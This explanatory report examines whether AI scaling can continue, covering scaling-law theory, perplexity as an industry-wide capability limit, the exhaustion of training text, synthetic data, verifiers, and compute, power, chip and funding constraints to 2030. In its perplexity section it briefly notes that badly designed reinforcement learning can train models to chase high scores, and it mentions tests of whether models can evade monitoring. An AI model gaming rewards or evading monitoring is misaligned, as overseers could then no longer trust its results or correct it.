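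Other research on that kind of extrapolation is discouraging. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling on only 39% of tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Zhang and colleagues cite this study, and some of their own data supports it. Among models straight out of pretraining, those trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less. Only the boundary for fully trained models rose consistently. The best performance developers can achieve therefore seems to rise more steadily with compute than the performance of individual models.

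It is easy to mistake the flat top of an S-shaped curve for a limit of the method. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, combined the Chinchilla exponent with an S-shaped curve for MMLU-Pro and found that accuracy levels off near 95%, with each tenfold increase in compute eventually adding only a percentage point or two. He concluded that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. But he based the curve on only two models, and many different curves fit two data points. Any test with a maximum score also forces the curve to flatten, however able the models become. Better training can also shift the whole curve without more compute, as the results in mathematics show.

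### Why loss follows a power law

A theory that explained why loss falls with scale might also predict where it will stop falling. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several, and two ideas have been especially influential.

One explanation for how loss falls with model size starts from the structure of the data. Passages of text can be represented as points in a space, with similar passages close together. A larger network can divide this space into smaller regions and fit each one separately. If the space has d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so roughly 2^d times as many parameters. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed this idea in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). In their simplest case, the error within a region is proportional to the square of its width, and the loss is proportional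 to the square of the error. Halving the width then cuts the loss 16-fold, so loss falls in proportion to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

This would explain why returns diminish so steeply, since language presumably varies in many ways. The theory is less useful for prediction. The Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.34, implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponent, 0.076, implies about 53. The fits differ partly because the earlier one did not include a floor on the error. Unless researchers can measure the dimension of language independently, the theory is consistent with either exponent.

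The other idea is that models learn the skills they need most often before rarer ones. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes very many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some are useful in almost every sentence, while others, such as completing a rare kind of proof, come up once in millions of words. If the frequency of the skills follows a power law, and a bigger network has room for proportionally more of them, the remaining loss follows a power law too.

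To match the Chinchilla exponent for size, a skill ten times further down the list would have to come up about 1/22 as often. Ten times the parameters would then cut the size penalty by 54%. Models learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the average prediction error falls smoothly. The theory reconciles smooth scaling laws with emergent abilities. It also implies that skills that matter a lot at work but seldom appear in text would come very late, which weakens the case that pretraining alone will reach AGI.

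Neither theory predicts when, or at what scale, the trend will end. In the region-based theory, loss keeps falling until the network has captured the finest detail in the data. In the skill-based theory, it keeps falling until the network runs out of skills to learn or the training text contains too few examples of the rare ones. Nobody knows how fine the detail is or how many skills there are. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network can learn every skill, so their theory can't show whether current methods have a limit.

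Berti and colleagues mention a more recent explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate by letting them overlap. The overlaps cause interference, and a wider network has less of it. On this account, the improvement from reduced interference should presumably end once a network is wide enough to keep all its features separate, but again, nobody knows how wide that is.

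Without a theory, forecasters have to assume that the slope they have measured will continue. Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), showed that it often doesn't. They fitted many kinds of results with a formula made of several power laws joined together. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this looks like a series of straight lines connected by bends. With one bend, and leaving out the floor, the formula is:

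y = b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input, such as compute, y is the error, and d is the value of x at which the curve bends. Well below d, the error falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so the curve becomes flatter after the bend if c₁ is negative and steeper if it is positive. The constant f determines how gradual the bend is.

Suppose error falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, which makes c₀ about 0.05, and that the trend goes flat at 10^26 operations (c₁ = −0.05) with a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.2). At 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute at the bend, the bend changes the error by about one part in ten million. No experiment could detect a change that small, and a curve about to become steeper would look the same. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged that their formula can forecast what lies beyond a sharp bend only if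 some of the measurements are close enough to it.

This doesn't make a bend likely. Loss has followed fairly straight lines so far, and scores on individual tasks bend much more often.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its own models and proposed that the whole industry use the measure to track AI's progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most new abilities ultimately come from better prediction. On a body of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached 0.91 and could make good use of written-out reasoning. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving open mathematical problems one after another. As perplexities, these are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. (They are far below Chinchilla's because code is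 more predictable than ordinary text.)

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. He also thinks that as loss approaches its unknown floor, smaller and smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability. Gwern made a similar argument in 2020. If they are right, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that ability is leveling off, but neither has a formula relating loss to ability.

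The figures only partly support Pachocki's claim. He acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the scale has so far described progress only afterwards. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the improvement must have come from later training and long chains of reasoning, and Pachocki says the measure's failure to capture reasoning is a weakness.

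Comparing models from different companies is also hard because developers split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has more to predict each time, so its loss per token may be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and split text the same way.

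Kaplan, whose 2020 work had made loss the standard measure of scaling, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI. As Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, it combines many tests into a single scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

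| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

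However, the same table offers some support for Pachocki. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Of the two models without that training, the one with lower loss scored ten points higher on the index. This fits what Du and colleagues found, that models with equal loss get equal scores when little else differs. Loss therefore appears to be a reasonable guide to what pretraining contributes to ability.

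Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. A cap on pretraining loss might also push developers to rely more on RL, and badly designed RL can train models to pursue high scores. Kaplan would rather combine an index of ability after all training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

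Ivanov estimated how much models improve without getting better at prediction. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (plausibly 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in prediction. The results were similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text, which answers one objection to OpenAI's use of code.

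That estimate comes from a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. Every model in the sample could already reason at length, so the estimate excludes the jump from GPT-4o to o1, when nearly all the gain came after pretraining. It also covers a period when pretraining was still improving. If loss stopped falling, developers might put more effort into the later stages and get faster gains from them. But gains from RL might depend on better pretrained models, in which case they would soon slow too.

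## Will training data run out?

Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow in proportion to model size, so a hundred times more compute calls for about ten times more text. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the ideal amount of text grows about 2.2-fold a year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of text on the web at only 3% a year. Developers must therefore run short of human-written text eventually, but people disagree about when that will happen and how much it matters.

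### The stock of human text

The standard forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The first version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues raised the estimate to about 300 trillion in a 2024 revision. By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could train better models than books and scientific papers, and that developers could use the same text several times.

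The revised estimate starts with the size of Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion pages. With an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate counts 10% to 40% of web text as good enough to train on, then multiplies that amount by up to five to allow for training on the same text more than once. The result is 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

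They projected demand by averaging two estimates. One assumed that datasets would keep growing at their historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, from around 10 trillion tokens. The other estimated how much compute developers would have and applied the Chinchilla rule to it. In the median case, demand catches up with supply in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text, the date moves up to 2027 at five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and to 2025 at a hundred times.

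So far the trend has roughly held. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, 2.4 times as many. If that growth continued, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027. But Epoch's list of datasets ends in August 2025, and OpenAI and Google had stopped reporting the size of their largest datasets well before then.

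Newer estimates add little. The AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, still projects that training data will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to The Living Library. Bengio and colleagues estimated high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and wrote that datasets were approaching this limit, yet Qwen3's dataset was already more than three times that size. The 300 trillion estimate is much higher, presumably because it includes filtered web pages and repeated use.

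Training text is already short in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). English text is also getting harder to access. *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (Exame, 2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, and that Reddit earns about $60 million a year by licensing its users' discussions. AI companies have started buying used books in bulk, in orders of up to a million, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. More of the web is also now written by machines. *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

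Using up the stock of text wouldn't stop progress at once. Under the published Chinchilla constants, training on 300 trillion tokens would reduce the penalty for limited data to 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla itself. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could then keep training larger models on the same text, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before leveling off.

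### Repeating the same text

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to test this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens without repetition.

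They fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R\* sets how fast repetition loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens. The table combines this formula with the published Chinchilla constants:

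| Passes | Equivalent new text | Value of the last pass, compared with new text | Penalty for limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion tokens | 100% | 0.094 |
| 4 | 37 trillion | 85% | 0.065 |
| 8 | 66 trillion | 65% | 0.055 |
| 16 | 105 trillion | 38% | 0.049 |
| 32 | 141 trillion | 13% | 0.045 |
| 64 | 158 trillion | 2% | 0.043 |

Each pass from the 12th on is worth less than half as much as new text, and each pass from the 37th on is worth less than a tenth as much. The total can't exceed the equivalent of 160 trillion tokens, however many passes the developer makes.

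Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text goes up. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional pass does more damage than the last, and that the damage starts sooner in larger models. The paper adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens.

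They then tested the model size and number of passes that each formula predicted would work best. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached a better perplexity of 17.7. In all their tests, the best number of passes was between three and five. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for about that much repetition in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so repeating text doesn't delay their date of 2028.

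### Learning more from a fixed stock

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. The usual method, tuned as well as possible, reached a loss of 3.75. They then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which makes memorizing harder. With weight decay at up to 30 times its usual strength, larger models kept improving toward a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

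Those limits are extrapolations to an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best combination the researchers trained, five 1.4-billion-parameter models, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Running several models for every answer would take a lot of computing power. But by training one small model partly on text written by eight others of its size, they kept 83% of the gain from averaging the eight.

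In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplemented strong weight decay by also training the model on a copy of each passage with random tokens hidden, so that it couldn't rely on memorized details. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, this cut the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that with somewhat more text, the technique is worth about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

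They also found that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape when text is scarce. It adds separate penalties for size and data, which implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. In their experiments, large models gained more. Their alternative, SoftQ, combines the two penalties:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When the number of parameters N is small, the first term in the brackets dominates and extra text hardly changes the loss. As N grows, the second term comes to dominate and extra text matters much more. The constant ρ determines how sharp this transition is. Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then predicted the losses for runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

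Extrapolating either study to frontier models would be risky. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 trained on. Their fits give a loss floor of around 1.9, while the SoftQ fit gives 0.31 on the same collection of web text. Even if the full fivefold gain carried over, it would cover only about two years of dataset growth at the historical rate.

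### Text written by models

Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text risks "model collapse", which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* that year. When they trained each new model on the output of the one before, rare cases disappeared and the text became more uniform with each generation.

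When models train on text written by earlier models, sampling alone can make rare facts disappear. Suppose a model includes a fact in one passage in a thousand on average, and writes a thousand passages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A successor trained only on those passages can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's output.

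The remedy is to keep the original text in the mix. Kim and colleagues had a small model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on both that text and the original text. The new model did better than the first. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the use of generated text on a large scale, with more than 8 trillion model-written tokens made for a training mix of 20 trillion. Most of the model-written tokens were rephrased web pages.

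Rephrasing existing text seems to work better than having a model write from scratch, as *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found in its own comparison. The paper also cites a study of over 1,000 models in which a mix with about 30% model-written text sped up learning substantially. In that study, generators with more than 8 billion parameters wrote no better training text than smaller ones, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from presenting the source in a new form rather than from what the generator knows. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers a reason. In earlier experiments, a model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same wording often still couldn't answer questions about it, but could after seeing it in varied wordings.

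A model can even be trained on synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) compared three copies of a model with 600 million parameters. The copy trained entirely on synthetic text beat the two trained on human text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. Part of that lead must come from format, because the synthetic text consisted of questions and answers much like those in the tests. Still, the result shows that one generation of carefully designed synthetic text doesn't cause collapse. The risk comes from repeating the process without adding anything from outside. Rephrasing adds no facts that the source or the generator lacked, so it helps developers get more out of existing human knowledge but doesn't add to it.

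### Video, audio and records of use

Villalobos and colleagues counted an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens of text. By that measure, the web held 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video (about 1.4 million years of footage). They concluded that this was not enough to prevent a shortage. Adding all of it to the indexed web would roughly quadruple the raw stock, but if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by less than two years. Even if people talked at a normal speed through every second of that video, transcripts would add only about 140 trillion tokens.

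How much video adds to the supply of training data depends on how it is measured against text. LeCun counts vision in raw bytes, which gives a vastly higher figure for each second of video. Bengio and colleagues tend toward a lower estimate, noting that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph and that developers need new techniques to learn much from it. Some of the data robots need isn't on the web. The startup Mecka AI pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, according to 姚 (2026) in *大模型竞争进入下半场*.

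Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. They calculated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also seriously breach people's privacy, and competing companies own different parts of it.

Records of how people use AI models are scarcer but probably more valuable per token. A programmer who runs a model's code and then asks for a correction provides information the model didn't have. Genewein and colleagues think that billions of users could supply a significant amount of training data just beyond a model's current abilities, but this is still a conjecture. Models also wrote much of the text in these records, so training on it without the users' reactions would carry the same risk of collapse as training on other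 model output.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A program that checks answers can provide feedback, as users' reactions do, but at a much larger scale. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 20 attempts, and the program can discard the incorrect ones. The remaining solutions are better than the model's average output, so training on them can improve the model, as can reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues report that developers trained reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models wrote and a verifier could check.

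Developers also need problems, and models can help write them. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary programming problems into open-ended ones. After training on these, a model with 27 billion parameters scored 19.8 on a test of open-ended programming, compared with 14.0 after training on human-selected problems and 11.2 after training on the original problems. A smaller model did slightly better with the human-selected problems (11.2) than with the generated ones (10.6).

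The check has to be very reliable, especially for hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, about 83% are wrong. A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore fill the training data with errors on hard ones, where a model has the most to learn.

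In mathematics and programming, proof checkers and test programs can be almost perfectly reliable. In medicine or law, developers mostly have to pay experts instead. 姚 cites a system for selecting cancer patients for trials, which the data company Snorkel AI built with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Even this narrow task took a lot of expert work. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying records and labeled 3,200 by hand to test the results. The final model was 93% accurate. Researchers are trying to train models to act as verifiers in such fields, but a verifier that shares the misconceptions of the model it checks will accept the resulting mistakes.

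Developers have postponed the data limit on pretraining but haven't removed it. Better training methods, video and private text might each add a year or two at the historical growth rate, and rephrasing existing text adds an amount that nobody has measured for frontier models. None of these keeps pace with growing compute indefinitely. Paying people to write more isn't practical either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

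For the later stages of training, a shortage of good tasks and reliable checks has largely replaced the shortage of text. The new shortage is less restrictive because a model can practice against a good test thousands of times, while a page of text loses most of its value after a few dozen readings. It also varies widely by field. Developers can generate checkable problems in mathematics and programming for as long as they can afford the compute. In fields where only an expert can judge the answer, the supply grows only as fast as developers can hire experts or build equally trustworthy verifiers.

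## Can compute keep growing?

A developer that runs short of text can still train larger models or do more reinforcement learning if it can get the compute, which requires chips, electricity, buildings and money.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2020. The largest training run it has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 800 times Chinchilla's total. Someone has probably trained a larger model since, but leading developers rarely publish the figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an unofficial estimate from the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is only 2.6 times Grok 4's total, so growth has slowed if the estimate is right.

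### What the growth consists of

Developers have scaled mostly by spending more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Multiplied, these rates give 5.2-fold growth in compute a year, close to the measured trend.

Some of the extra money has paid for longer runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but expects this growth to stop at around nine months, which developers should reach in about 2027. Run length has a limit because a developer who wants to finish a model by a fixed date gets more training time by starting earlier, but is then committed to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of T years is proportional to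 T · e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Genewein and colleagues' rates of 1.5-fold a year for chips and threefold for methods make g about 1.5, so the best length is about eight months.

Competition may push developers to end training runs sooner. In a 2025 podcast with fellow Epoch AI researcher Jaime Sevilla, Yafah Edelman thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a run, because a company still has to turn the trained model into a product. Sevilla and Edelman estimated that if runs don't get longer, training compute will grow 2.5-fold to threefold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could keep up the fivefold pace for a while by devoting whole data centers to one run, but Edelman doubted that they would.

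### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether fourfold growth could last until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimates for each constraint were:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (operations) |
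|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The forecast could still come true if growth slows to threefold a year, which would deliver the 400-fold increase from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At 2.5-fold a year, compute would reach only about 7 × 10^28 FLOP by then.

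### Power and construction

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on growth in compute. Its calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so all of them together need 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times the compute. But chips would be four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. The power needed would grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts (GW).

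The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting 6 GW to the right places in time. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years. The average wait to connect a new plant to the grid had reached five years, and transformers can take two years to arrive. AI companies can't remove these delays by spending more, but they can buy sites that already have a grid connection. Epoch AI estimated that power in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, even if AI companies had to pay for the power plants themselves.

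So far, power has held developers back less than the forecast implied. The forecast projected about 30 GW for all U.S. AI data centers in 2030, of which the best-supplied company might use 8 GW for one run. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it plans internally for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would have 40% of the projected national total three years early, though some of its sites are abroad and plans this large often slip.

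Construction is also fast, at about two years for a gigawatt data center. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have that of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold since August 2024. Any site this large that will open by early 2028 should already be under construction, so the slowdown may be real. But Epoch's data covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and developers can link several sites for one training run.

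Construction time has already delayed larger runs once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have used at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, while OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

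### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be around 100 million. It expected the main manufacturing bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins that memory to the processors.

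Manufacturers have since expanded quickly. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. But growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs that it has slowed further since 2024. Those signs are not statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

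Leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a few years by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If the two leaders together had 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute couldn't grow much faster than chip production.

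### Communication delays

Adding chips doesn't always make a run finish sooner. A developer divides the training text into batches and updates the model after each one. Chips can work on different parts of a batch at once, but each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips lose a little time exchanging results at every layer. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each update. The shortest possible run is therefore:

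minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, well over the estimated stock of usable human text. With 60 million tokens per batch, the figure Epoch AI uses, the run would take about 14 million batches. If the model has 350 layers and each adds 400 microseconds of delay per batch, the delays total 22 days, which is easily manageable.

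If the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, as Epoch AI assumes, the delay grows with compute to the power of two-thirds. A run about 40 times larger would then spend nine months on delays alone. The distance between data centers matters less. Sending updates around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber would take 0.11 seconds per batch, adding 17 days to the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers therefore won't have to solve the problem of delays until after 2030, and better networks or larger batches may postpone it further.

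### What a leading run would cost

Bengio and colleagues' estimate of $500 million for a frontier run is a reasonable starting point for projecting the cost of future runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions. For power, the starting point is roughly 0.2 GW, which is implied by OpenAI's use of more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. Performance per dollar is rising 1.49-fold a year. Performance per watt is rising about 1.4-fold a year, judging by the largest sites, where computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

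The table shows what happens if training compute grows fourfold (the lower figures) or fivefold (the higher ones) each year and runs get no longer:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to 2026 | 1 | 16 to 25 | 256 to 625 |
| Cost of compute for the run | $0.5 billion | $3.6 to 5.6 billion | $26 to 63 billion |
| Power | 0.2 GW | 1.6 to 2.4 GW | 12 to 30 GW |
| Cost of building the data centers | $10 billion | $80 to 120 billion | $0.6 to 1.5 trillion |

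The run costs much less than the data centers because it uses them for only a few months, and they can do other work the rest of the time.

The 2028 figures look achievable because they require only a fraction of the capacity OpenAI plans to have in 2027. By 2030, even fourfold growth would require a company to spend about $600 billion on facilities for its largest run. Tripling the length of the run would cut the power to between 4 and 10 GW and reduce the cost of the facilities by the same proportion, but developers can do that only once. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on the same forum as the estimate for 2026, gives a more cautious forecast of 2 GW training systems in 2028 and 5 GW systems between 2029 and 2031. After that, compute would grow little faster than performance per dollar.

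Industry-wide spending reaches a limit earlier. Annual capital spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies have taken most of the available chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of world output. Fourfold growth therefore probably ends around 2029, unless AI has made the world economy grow much faster by then.

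Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If spending grew 5% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy, better chips would still raise annual purchases of compute about 1.6-fold each year. Developers would also keep most of the chips they already had.

### How money could run out first

Large technology companies have paid for most of the construction so far. The Next Web (2026) reports that forecasts of their AI-related capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI found from the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23%. On those trends, the group's capital spending would exceed its cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already did by early 2026, while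 Microsoft's would not until 2028.

All five companies remain profitable, but if these trends continued to 2028, they would have to fund almost half of their capital spending from reserves, lenders or shareholders. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If the five companies instead limited spending growth to 23%, the compute they bought each year would grow about 1.8-fold.

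Because AI companies depend on outside money, scaling could stop even while it still worked. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will use, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. Suppose demand in 2028 is half what a developer expected. The developer still owes rent on its data centers, so it cancels later orders. Lenders become nervous and charge other developers more. The chips that secure the loans also lose value quickly, because at current rates of improvement, new chips can do the work of two-year-old ones for 45% of the price.

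Losses could spread through companies that finance their own customers. Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, while OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Such losses would leave developers with less compute for training, and the resulting slowdown in progress could discourage more investors. A technical slowdown could also trigger the losses. Landymore quotes Bengio's warning that many of the people investing trillions expect AI to keep advancing at about its current pace.

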